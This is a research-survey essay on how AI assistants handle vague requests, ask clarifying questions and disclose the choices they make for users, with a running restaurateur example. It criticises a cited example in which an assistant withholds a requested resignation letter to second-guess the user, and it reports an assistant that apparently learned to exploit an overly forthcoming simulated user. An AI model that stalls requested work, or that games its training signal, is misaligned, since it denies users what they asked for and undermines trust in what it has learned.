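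The companies also largely agree on what the assistant should do about a mistake it notices along the way, such as a wrong date. OpenAI gives the example of a short function meant to find the smallest number in a list, but which returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. A user asks the model to add type labels, which state what kind of value each variable holds. In a chat, the model should add the labels and mention the fault without fixing it. If a developer has asked for the code alone, the model should leave the fault in place without comment. If a school's software sent the student's essay and requested only the revised text, the assistant would therefore leave the wrong date in and not mention it.

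The two companies differ more over what to assume about the student's broader goals. OpenAI tells its models to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement, and to point out briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's goals. Anthropic's example involves someone who may not want to be taught. If a student hasn't indicated whether she wants to learn, OpenAI's default gives the assistant a stronger reason to mention that she might learn more by revising the essay herself.

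OpenAI wants such remarks to be brief and respectful, but in one of its examples the assistant delays the task to make them. A user who is fed up with missing promotions asks for a resignation letter because he is quitting tomorrow. The compliant reply reminds him that he has been saving for a home and suggests other paths before drafting anything, while just writing the letter counts as a violation. Yet the assistant could have written the letter and added a sentence about the savings. By withholding the draft, the assistant asks him to remake a decision he had already made, and treats his earlier goal as better evidence of what he wants than his latest request.

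Neither document explains how to distinguish flow from content. Improving an essay's flow usually involves adding transitions, and a transition can make a claim. If the student writes that the cars are expensive and that few people trust them, and the assistant joins the two statements with "so", it has added the claim that the price causes the distrust, though she asked only for smoother sentences. An assistant that took both documents seriously would at least prefer "and" to "so", or tell her which links it had added.

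### What the documents leave unsettled

Neither company tells its models what to do about giving different users similar results. OpenAI does ask for creativity, and gives the example of a user who wants a witty name for a podcast about property in Las Vegas. It treats "vegas living" as a violation because it is a cliché, and "The House Always Wins" as a good answer. But the second name may be the one most models would suggest, so every user who asks could receive it. A model can avoid familiar clichés, but a single conversation contains no information about what it has suggested in thousands of others.

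Another of OpenAI's rules probably makes results more alike. When a request is ambiguous, the model should generally assume that the user has goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This reduces wrong guesses and needless questions for each user, but if the model assumes that every restaurateur has average taste, it will give them all much the same typeface.

Anthropic's constitution comes closer to the problem. It asks Claude to be wary of homogenizing the world's diversity, and to think of its responses as policies, since many people with different needs send it similar messages. That could justify varying a palette from one restaurant to the next, but the constitution doesn't say so. It also gives Claude no way to decide how much it may worsen its guess for one owner to keep a town's restaurants distinct.

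OpenAI's rules leave a different gap when the model chooses a supplier. One of the root rules forbids OpenAI's models to pursue revenue for the company or any other model provider. In the example, the model tells a user who is short of money that the free plan may still serve her well. The rule concerns the model's goals, but a model can favour OpenAI by default without aiming to earn it revenue. In the Free Systems test, the coding agent nearly always picked OpenAI's own software kit. It may not have broken any rule, but the user still ended up with OpenAI as her supplier.

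By 2025, Google had published a statement about its Gemini app that was much shorter than OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. In it, Google asked Gemini to follow the user's directions and adapt to her needs within limits. The statement contained little about when to guess, disclose a guess or ask the user.

### Whether the models follow these rules

OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how closely its models follow it. The Spec also covers dangerous requests, factual accuracy, tone and much else, so a model could have a good overall score and still handle open choices badly. The useful scores here are those for individual rules, such as the rules on stating assumptions and on leaving the rest of a text alone.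 The tests predate the October 2026 revision.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, tested whether 16 models from six developers complied with their developers' published documents. It split the documents into more than 100 statements about behaviour. For each statement, a model wrote test prompts, the developer's models answered them, and other models judged whether the answers complied. The study found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

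The judges included the companies' own models, and a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when its own model is the judge. A failure is therefore informative, though the judge may be wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because a model and a judge from the same company may miss the same errors. For example, if the model drops a "perhaps" to improve the style and the judge scores the change as harmless, the test will miss it. The models are also more than a year old, so the figures don't measure how well current ones comply.

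Cahyono's November 2026 experiment is more recent and closer to the subject, although it was not designed to test either document. When the user had a stored preference for short answers, the Anthropic and OpenAI models each left out something the user needed to know in more than a tenth of their answers, even though both companies ask their models to be forthcoming with such information.

Compliance is also hard to measure where the documents are vague. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request to delete all of a user's emails is easy to classify, but choosing a booking system for a restaurateur is harder, because one provider may suit nine owners in ten, switching later is a nuisance, and she has already answered four questions. Two careful readers of the Spec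 could disagree about whether the assistant should ask her another question.

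## Asking questions and helping users work out what they want

A question helps only if the user can answer it. The restaurateur can easily say that she closes on Mondays, so the assistant needs to notice that the opening hours are missing and ask. But she may not be able to say which palette she means by "warm" until the assistant has helped her form a preference.

### Training a model to ask about what is missing

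Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. They needed requests with known gaps, so they started from very detailed descriptions of photographs and removed information:

1. A model splits a description into separate details, such as "The caution sign is weathered", and writes a yes-or-no check for each.
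2. The program hides between 1 and 15 details, picking important ones more often, and a model turns the rest into a natural request.
3. The assistant sees only this request. It asks one question at a time, and a model that has the full description answers as the user.
4. The assistant writes its own description of the picture, and another model checks which hidden details it contains.

In one case, the request mentioned a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole but left out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign.

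The reward r for a conversation is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovers, so six out of eight earns 0.75. The model holds 32 separate conversations about each request, and the training program compares each reward with their average:

A_j = r_j − (r_1 + … + r_32) / 32

If the average is 0.5, the conversation with a reward of 0.75 gets a score of +0.25, and training makes the model's words in it more likely. A conversation that recovered only two details gets −0.25, and its words become less likely. Details that the model can guess from the request alone raise all 32 rewards by about the same amount, so subtracting the average mostly removes their effect. The remaining differences in score are largely due to the questions.

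On 78 new requests, a simulated user answered one question for each hidden detail. The trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 14% and the untrained one 15%, so training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. Training was less successful at teaching the model when to stop asking. Trained models that could choose how many to ask recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less, largely because they asked too few questions.

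The reward also counts every hidden detail equally. Pranav and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast, in which the wood of the table matters more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Weighting the details by importance didn't change the assistants' ranking, but a model set those weights without information about what the picture was for.

### Why people left out what they could see

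The researchers then tested the model with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half of the rounds used the trained model.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
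| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain is the final picture's improvement over one generated from the participant's first prompt. The trained model nearly doubled it, but both gains are small on a scale that ends at 1, and participants weren't asked whether they were happier with the result. People read and wrote more with the trained model but finished sooner, which partly answers the objection that questions interrupt.

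The untrained model often asked narrow questions, such as what colour the lanterns were. The trained model more often asked what a part of the picture, such as the background, should include. Participants gave the trained model longer answers, with fewer guesses like "I think maybe gothic revival". A broad question lets the user pick out what is worth mentioning, which the model could not learn from the reward.

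Questions helped even though the photograph stayed on the screen, the researchers had promised a bonus for close matches, and the typical first prompt already ran to 74 words. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people leave out what seems obvious to them and can't anticipate everything an assistant will need, though the study didn't ask participants for their reasons. The restaurateur, for example, may not think to mention that she closes on Mondays because she has done it for so long. A photograph also contains far more than anyone would type, and people deciding what to include don't know which gaps the generator would fill correctly by itself.

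### What simulated users get wrong

During training, a simulated user answered the assistant's questions. A simulated user is a model that plays a user with hidden preferences, so that researchers can score an assistant's questions and guesses. Pranav and colleagues' two training runs took about 150,000 conversations, which would have been impractical with people. The drawback is that the assistant learns what works on the simulated user, which may differ from what works on people.

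Simulated users tend to be too helpful. In the planning study by Tang and colleagues, people responding to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it far more often than a simulated user did. Simulated users also don't lose patience the way people do. Pranav and colleagues gave some of theirs a random limit on how many questions they would answer. Real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had said enough, and a random limit can't reproduce that. An assistant trained on impatient simulated users did no better even with other impatient simulated users, recovering 66% of the details compared with 69% for one trained on patient users.

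An assistant may also learn to exploit the simulated user. The researchers told their simulated user to reveal one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to the assistant they later tested on people contained two or more hidden details. For 81% of the details it revealed, the assistant had asked only about a topic, such as the sign, and not the particular property. Only 1% were details the assistant hadn't asked about at all, so it did earn most of its reward by asking. But it may have learned to ask broad questions partly because the simulated user answered them so readily.

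All of these simulated users worked from a finished description. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task often have uncertain or changing preferences, a case their experiment did not cover.

### When the user has not decided yet

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that assistants handle such users badly by treating their prompts as complete statements of what they want and making decisions the users haven't reached yet. They call this a Fantasia interaction, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood.

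They argue that someone writing an essay usually moves from a vague idea to a definite one, and that her first prompt reflects an aim that is still changing. The assistant commits to one reading of that prompt and returns a polished essay, with the structure, tone and argument already settled.

Jo and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. In premature execution, the assistant does the work before the user has formed her preferences. In anchoring, its first version limits what she considers afterwards. In false satisfaction, the result pleases her at the time but serves her longer-term goals poorly. All three could happen to the restaurateur if the assistant gives her a finished terracotta website on the first evening. She might spend the next week comparing shades of terracotta instead of considering other colors.

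They see causes among both users and developers. Users like quick results, don't know what other kinds of help they could request, and often can't put their aims into words. Developers train models to carry out instructions immediately and give users a single text box, which encourages one-shot requests.

They argue that asking more clarifying questions wouldn't be enough because most methods for training models to ask them assume that the user already has a fixed preference. They tested two earlier research models on writing, education and advice tasks. CollabLLM, trained to collaborate over several turns, often delivered finished work too early. Star-Gate, trained to ask questions, tended to ask generic ones that delayed useful help.

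Jo and colleagues want the assistant to infer how far the user has worked out what she wants, show her that guess so she can correct it, and choose its help accordingly. A writer with only a topic might get several possible angles, and one with a full outline might get a draft. They support the proposal with examples, but have not tested it or measured how often Fantasia interactions occur. They accept that the approach creates a tension between usability and paternalism, since many users prefer a fast answer that takes little effort, as an owner who needs her site by Friday might.

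Showing a finished draft early can sometimes help, because some people find out what they want by disliking the first version. Jo and colleagues propose measuring anchoring by how closely the final result resembles the assistant's early suggestions, but the resemblance would also be high if the first suggestion had been right.

### How DiscoverLLM models a preference that is still forming

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to show people possibilities. Their simulated user has a tree of preferences, from broad to specific. To build the tree, they start with a finished story, article or drawing. A model lists the requirements the piece meets, rewrites them in increasingly vague terms, and arranges them into a tree. In their example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to a cat and an indoor setting.

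At the start, the simulated user knows only her broadest preferences and can't ask for anything more specific. She can discover that she wants a cat only after discovering that she wants a pet. If the assistant then writes a cat into the story or asks whether she would like one, she recognises the preference and can state it from then on. If it asks "what type of pet?", she has no answer and nothing changes. Enough near misses, such as offering a dog, move the preference from undiscovered to emerging, when she can hint at it, and later to discovered.

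The reward for each reply is

R = (number of newly discovered preferences) − min(1, λ · max(0, length − τ))

where length counts tokens, τ is the length allowed without penalty, and λ sets how fast the penalty grows. A reply that uncovers two preferences and runs long enough for a penalty of 0.5 earns 1.5.

The model learns when to explore and when to refine from which replies earn rewards, without a separate rule. While the user is vague, several different options are more likely to include something she will recognise as what she wants. Once she has a definite preference, a draft that includes it can help her discover more specific ones.

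In one conversation, a user asked for a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the chief executive, and was vaguely unhappy with the first draft's setting. The untrained Qwen3-8B kept revising details of the same story. The trained version offered three distinct settings, and the user realised she wanted cyberpunk. Across the creative writing tests, the untrained model offered a single version at every turn in 91% of its three-turn sequences. A model that had only imitated good sample conversations made the opposite mistake. In 43% of its sequences, every turn offered options or asked questions. The model that uncovered the most preferences had the most balanced mixture of these responses.

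That version scored 45.2% for discovery in creative writing, compared with 39.0% for the untrained model when instructed to help users discover what they want. The trained version's finished stories met 33.7% of the specific preferences, compared with 30.8% for the untrained model's. These percentages exclude preferences that were too easy or too hard to show a difference between the models. In technical writing, a second model, Llama, gained nothing from the training.

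The same instructions made the untrained Llama worse, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The simulation's rules guaranteed this result, so it isn't strong evidence against asking open questions of real people, who can sometimes improvise a useful answer.

The test with real people gave weaker results. Seventy-five participants each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. With the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the plain model and 72% for the one given instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Users of the trained model spent less time and were satisfied earlier in the conversation. Some found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it had deleted an idea they had asked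 it to adjust.

### Whether options reveal a preference or create one

Another participant wrote that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". It may have done so, or it may have offered an idea that the participant adopted and later remembered as their own.

The simulation can't separate these cases because the researchers fix its tree in advance, so an option outside the tree can never create a new preference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may build preferences out of what the assistant shows them, which would give it more influence than their model allows. They checked all 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. That fits their assumption that preferences mostly become more specific, but users steered by the assistant would have no reason to reverse either.

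The options also lacked variety, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the limited diversity of language models' output. If an assistant offers thousands of restaurateurs nearly the same three palettes, their websites may end up looking alike even though each of them made a real choice.

### What answers are worth to a coding agent

Researchers can use software tests to measure how much a user's answers improve the result. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 freelance jobs from Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, into programming tasks. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. It then had to build the software without further contact, and the software had to pass every test.

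| Coding agent | No contact with the client | After questioning the client | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing information. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in the main comparison, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Another model checked the simulated clients' replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw them, so these clients were better at answering than many real ones.

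Agents can also misunderstand the answers they get. Li and colleagues separately tested whether the agents knew what the client wanted. Agents gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had left out of the request but then fully explained. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user revealed requirements gradually and criticised the work along the way, which roughly halved the success of the strongest models. The models seldom failed only because they hadn't drawn out the information; they also forgot requirements and introduced faults as the feedback accumulated. The restaurateur may explain her deposit policy perfectly and still need to check what the site charges.

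### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Li and colleagues told their agents to clarify the important details, so their results don't show whether the agents would have asked unprompted. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that the models of its time struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on different kinds of gap. They made the goal, context or constraints of each of 48 tasks either ambiguous or missing. Five models worked on the tasks in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

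When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some stopped to ask questions. When the constraints were unclear, they completed almost as many tasks as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the intended limits fell by 73 points. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer from runs with full instructions. By that estimate, answering the agents' questions could have helped them finish more tasks but would not have prevented most of the violations.

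A missing limit is harder to notice than a missing goal because it doesn't stop the work or leave anything visibly wrong. An agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, and some of these rules were impossible to guess. But the user can't assume her instructions were complete just because the agent finished the job. How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models, so the same model may ask a user more or fewer questions depending on the product she uses.

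### Questions that need expertise

An agent may notice missing information but ask for it in a way the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters* by removing information from software bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. A user can answer "Which Python version?", but "What is the middleware execution order?" asks about the inside of a program she may never have looked at. Answerable questions tended to concern things a user can see, copy or try out.

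They trained a small model to ask answerable questions about the information that most affected success. A separate coding agent then worked on 250 faults with the answers:

| Who asked | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When the researchers left answerability out of its training, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults, hardly more than it did without asking any questions. Even with the full training, only about 37% of the model's questions were answerable. The full report is also an imperfect substitute for a person, who may know more than she wrote down or less than an expert would have written.

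Many technical questions can be rephrased as questions about what the user does or wants to happen, and these are usually better to ask. The restaurateur can't say whether her menu should be stored in a database, but the assistant can ask whether she will change it herself every week and work out the rest from her answer.

### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or ask for approval (11%). Of the users' interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or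 a correction, some of which Claude Code might have learned earlier by asking.

These categories come from Claude's own reading of the sessions. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so the figures measure how often it asks, not how well.

A second report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which programming language to use. That division seems sensible if the execution decisions are only technical. But leaving out a limit on failed logins looks like a technical decision, and it also sets a policy for guests. If nobody discussed that rule, a classifier that lists the decisions in a transcript could easily miss it.

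Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of it. This knowledge need not include programming. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. The restaurateur has the same kind of expertise about her bookings, so the assistant learns the most from her by asking about them.

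### How people brief an AI for long tasks

People who expect no questions from an assistant try to answer them all in advance. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for the same long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI. The briefs for colleagues gave the aim and left the route open, while those for the AI included detailed steps, approved sources and rules about when to stop. One participant assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead".

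That participant's brief for the AI contained everything in the colleague's version, plus a long list of extra instructions. The AI was to report at least once a day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether its thinking had changed. It was to explore as widely as it saw fit but also to "never make assumptions", although no agent could work on an open-ended project without making some.

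The participants didn't want to write this way. They wanted an AI that questions the goal at the start, produces a rough draft so they can see what they are asking for, does a quick test run of the whole job, and checks in at sensible moments. Nobody ran the briefs, so the study can't show which would have worked better, only what experienced users expect of AI. The tracks also weaken the user's ownership in a way the participants may not have intended. To write them, a person has to decide many details before she has seen anything, including some on which she has no opinion yet.

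### Open questions, multiple choice and contrasting drafts

An assistant that wants the user's decision can put the choice to her in several forms.

| Form | Example for the restaurateur | What she needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What should guests know before they visit?" | An answer she can put into words | She has none, or gives a vague one |
| Multiple choice | "Do you take bookings by phone, online or both?" | Enough knowledge to tell the options apart | Her answer isn't listed, or she takes the first one |
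| Contrasting drafts | The same home page in three palettes | Only to recognise what she likes | She has more to look at, and all of it is the assistant's idea |

None of these studies compares all three forms on the same task. Pranav and colleagues' results favour broad, open questions when the user knows the answer, but their training also made the questions longer, so the form may not explain the whole gain. Multiple choice is quicker to answer and can teach the user what the possibilities are. However, it lets the assistant decide which options the user considers, and adding "something else" helps only if she can think of another option.

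Contrasting drafts suit users who haven't formed a preference yet, but how the assistant makes the drafts affects how much they steer the user's choice. If three drafts differ in palette, layout and photographs, the user may pick one for its photograph and get its palette by accident. The assistant can avoid this by changing only the palette. The palettes also have to differ substantially, because if all three were shades of terracotta, the assistant would already have chosen the color. Rough drafts may be better than polished ones, because they take less time to produce and the user may feel freer to reject them all.

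The assistant often can't tell beforehand whether the user has a preference, but her reply is a good clue. If she answers an open question about the palette with "not sure, something different", a second open question will probably get the same answer, so the assistant should show her some palettes instead. If she looks at three palettes and replies with the exact green of her awning, she already knew what she wanted and the assistant could have asked her.

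## Showing users the choices already made

Two people gave ChatGPT the same film data and asked how budgets and earnings had changed over the years. Their line charts had almost identical designs but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one chart and added them up in the other. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the pair as an example of a decision that ChatGPT made without disclosing it. The study covered 60 sessions in which 20 people with no training in data analysis or chart design worked with ChatGPT.

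Both charts could be correct. Suppose ten films earned $50 million each in one year, and thirty films earned $30 million each a decade later. Average earnings fell by 40%, while total earnings rose from $500 million to $900 million. Someone deciding whether to invest in a film needs the average, and someone studying the size of the industry needs the total. Either person could have said which she wanted, but only if she knew there was a choice.

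Participants rarely found such choices by checking. Across the 60 sessions, they made only three attempts to verify the data or the method, and their average confidence in the results was 3.73 out of 5. ChatGPT drew 178 charts but explained a design or analysis decision only 13 times. When the researchers gave the 60 opening prompts to two other assistants, Gemini offered explanations 15 times, compared with 4 for ChatGPT. Claude sometimes left out data points, such as film genres with very few films, without mentioning it.

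### Putting the notice where the choice shows

Lee and colleagues recommend disclosing a consequential choice beside the part of the chart it affects. Both participants would have seen the words "average per film" next to the line while they were reading the trend. A separate explanation helps less, because people who delegate an analysis may not know which choices to ask about. They also warn that a full list of choices would overwhelm novices, so the assistant should show the ones that change the chart's meaning and collapse the rest. The researchers based this advice on the failures they saw and haven't tested a system that follows it.

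On the restaurateur's website, a bad disclosure might look like this:

> Your site is ready. I chose a warm terracotta palette, an elegant serif typeface, a card layout and an easy online booking system, all following best practice for restaurants.

Every word of it may be true. But it mostly lists things she can see for herself, and "easy" is all she learns about the one choice that will cost her money every week. "Best practice" presents a set of defaults as if the assistant had reasons for choosing them for her. A better disclosure would be spread over the site:

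Beside the booking button, the assistant tells the user that the booking provider charges $1 per guest and holds their guest list, and that switching is easy now but harder once they take bookings. Beside the family story, it says it left out the opening year because the user didn't give one. Above the publish button, it says the site keeps guests' details until the user deletes them, and suggests setting a time limit. It folds away 34 smaller choices, including colours and typefaces.

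The advice about charts doesn't cover the third notice. A notice about an average can appear beside its line on the chart, but nothing on the page shows a rule for storing data. The assistant therefore has to choose a time for the notice instead of a place, and the last chance to show it before guests are affected is when the user publishes the site.

### Lists, labels, controls and versions

The simplest form of disclosure is a list of assumptions. The user reads what the assistant assumed and replies if she wants anything changed. A list can include choices that the output doesn't show, but only those the assistant recognised as choices. An agent that never considered limiting failed logins will not mention that the limit is missing. The list may also be inaccurate, since the programming libraries models say they prefer can differ from the ones they use.

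Labels can show which parts came from the user and which from the system. On the restaurant's site, the sentences she typed might appear in black and the assistant's in grey, so she would know where to look for invented facts about her grandmother and correct them. Ram and colleagues found that interactive AI systems seldom record who contributed what when the user and the system shape a request together. CoExploreDS, a tool for exploring design problems, is an exception that uses the fill of each element to show who contributed it.

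Labels work badly once the user's and the AI's contributions mix. If a writer rewrites half of a sentence the AI suggested, neither the AI's colour nor the writer's is right for it. Many labels also disappear too soon. *Who Owns the Text?* describes a writing editor in which a suggestion is grey while the writer considers it and turns black as soon as she accepts it. Some people surveyed by Wei and colleagues feared that a plain "made with AI" label shown to others would erase their own contribution. Those cautiously open to disclosure generally preferred to explain how they had used the AI.

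Editable controls show a choice as a setting with its current value, such as a menu set to "average" beside the chart. The user can change that value without changing anything else. Requests in words are less reliable because the assistant may redraw the whole chart to make one correction. In the chart study, 11 of 16 attempts to remove visual clutter failed, and one participant said that a single adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". Lee and colleagues therefore want controls that preview each change before applying it.

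A control covers only the choices its designer included, and users still need judgement to use it well. Unusable charts appeared only in sessions where participants specified or questioned the design. Those sessions were also longer, averaging 3.8 prompts compared with 1.5 when participants left the design to ChatGPT, so there was more opportunity for something to go wrong.

Alternative versions can reveal that a choice exists. If ChatGPT had drawn the average and the total side by side, both participants would have seen that the trend depended on the method, and each could have picked the chart that answered her question. This works only when the differences are visible, and two restaurant sites with different rules for deleting guests' details look the same. Comparing versions also takes effort. Gemini often stacked several charts in one reply, and readers had to scroll back and forth between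 them.

### Approving a specification before the code exists

With a written specification, the user reads, corrects and approves a description of what the software will do before the agent writes the code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes the specification as a contract between people and agents, from which the agents derive code, tests and documentation. In vibe coding, the reasons for a choice are in a chat that people rarely keep. If the restaurateur hires a developer next year, a specification would show the developer that she deliberately chose to delete guests' details after six months. The paper draws mostly on practitioners' reports, talks and tools, and presents its account as a first step, not a tested theory.

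Claude Code's Plan Mode and Amazon's Kiro produce plans or design documents for users to review. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) compared such plans with a list of separate decisions. Fourteen programmers each added one feature to a conference website with Claude Code, which wrote a plan in prose, and another with the researchers' own tool, Aporia. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, stores every answer in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests for each decision. Both tools used the same model.

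Afterwards, the programmers described the rules their software enforced, such as who could read a submitted paper, without looking at the code. Of the rules they described, 12.1% conflicted with what the code did when they had used Claude Code, compared with 4.7% when they had used Aporia. That is roughly one false belief per programmer with Claude Code and one for every two programmers with Aporia. One programmer wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", although the code let them open the paper. The programmers also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and the effort they reported did not differ significantly.

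Aporia differed from the plan in its questions, its list and its tests, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Participants rated the list 4.4 out of 5 and the tests 3.3. Most said they didn't always read the tests. Kasibatla and colleagues conclude that people working quickly with an agent will use a record of decisions only if they can take it in at a glance. In the pilot studies, showing too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so the researchers settled on five at a time.

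Neither tool guaranteed that programmers paid attention. One participant realised during the survey that they had not been "careful enough to approve the plan", and another admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions. On average, the finished code contained 1.7 rules that were missing from the programmer's description when they used Aporia, and 2.6 when they used the plan, though this difference may be due to chance.

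A smaller test also slightly favours organised records. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) reports on ten experienced researchers and developers who judged proposed changes to software. Their approval decisions were adequate in 18 of 20 cases when they worked from raw fragments of source material, and in all 20 when a ledger organised the same facts.

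Many people who use agents read the result afterwards, but this is a weak substitute for knowing what the agent will do. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 73.9% review an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% check its logs or reasoning. According to the study, reviewing an agent's actions does not mean that people can anticipate or verify them.

An approval request could be worded to make it harder for users to answer automatically. They can answer "Delete guests' details after 24 months?" with a click, but "Delete guests' details after how many months?" requires them to enter a number. The second wording returns the choice to the user, so it suits only the few decisions that matter most.

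### Experiments on felt ownership

Disclosure tells people who made a choice, which is separate from whether the result feels like theirs. Most experiments on this feeling of ownership concern writing. An early example, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), reports two studies with 30 and 96 people. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, yet they did not publicly name the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text.

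Users can have more influence by writing longer requests. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people either wrote short stories themselves or prompted a model to write them, using prompts of various lengths. They felt more ownership when their prompts were longer. Their comments suggest that they thought harder about longer prompts and contributed more of the plot, and the finished stories also kept more of what they had typed. The researchers then designed a submit button that users must hold down longer when the prompt is short, which led people to write more. A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), again found that people felt more ownership with longer prompts. It also cites work in which paragraph-long suggestions reduced ownership more than single-sentence ones.

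In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether the person or the model should lead. They asked 486 people to think of a new use for a car part, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of four versions of GPT-4.1. In the model-led version, the participant typed a short idea and the model rewrote it. In the question version, the model gave facts and analogies, followed by questions the participant had to answer to develop the idea. A third version gave suggestions, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot.

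People in the question group felt more ownership than those in the model-led group, by 0.57 standard deviations, and their ideas were more varied, but they found the task considerably more demanding. Suggestions also made the task demanding, but did not significantly raise ownership. But experts from the car industry rated the model's rewrites highest, at 0.55 standard deviations above unassisted ideas, compared with 0.36 for the question group's ideas.

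The researchers read 20 conversations from each version. In the model-led version, 90% of participants simply accepted the rewrite. That group had been limited to ten words for the first idea, which left them little to feel ownership of. But in a second experiment with 640 people, every group had the same limit, and the conclusions were the same.

The survey of everyday tasks by Wei and colleagues is consistent with the experiments' finding that people need to have worked on a result before it feels like theirs. Respondents recalled feeling that work was theirs when they had led or revised it. Even a bad draft could help. One respondent felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly", since the failure had shown them what they didn't want.

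### Feeling more ownership without having more control

Some changes to an interface raise felt ownership without giving the user any new decision. The clearest case is in *Who Owns the Text?*, where 176 people each wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions one sentence at a time, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from a writing coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, felt ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Each kind of help was paired with a different type of document, so the documents themselves may explain part of the gap.

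The second part of the experiment doesn't have that problem. For half of the participants, chosen at random, the system analysed a sample of their earlier writing and matched its suggestions to their style. These participants had the same buttons as everyone else. The matching raised felt ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the share of AI text in the final drafts, which was around 30%, by about five percentage points.

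That could be a real gain, because a writer may well endorse a suggestion that uses the words she would have chosen. But a suggestion can match her style and still have the wrong content. If the assistant had written about the grandmother's recipes in the restaurateur's own blunt sentences, she would probably have felt closer to the story and had less reason to question the false date.

The button that encourages longer prompts has a similar limit. Users who write longer prompts decide more of the result, so some of the added ownership rests on real decisions. But the restaurateur could write forty words about candlelight and wooden tables without deciding who holds her guest list. Similarly, the student website builders' sense of control showed no link with how distinctive their sites were. A company that measured only how much users felt they owned their sites could improve its score without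 telling them about any of the choices made for them.

### Suggestions remembered as one's own ideas

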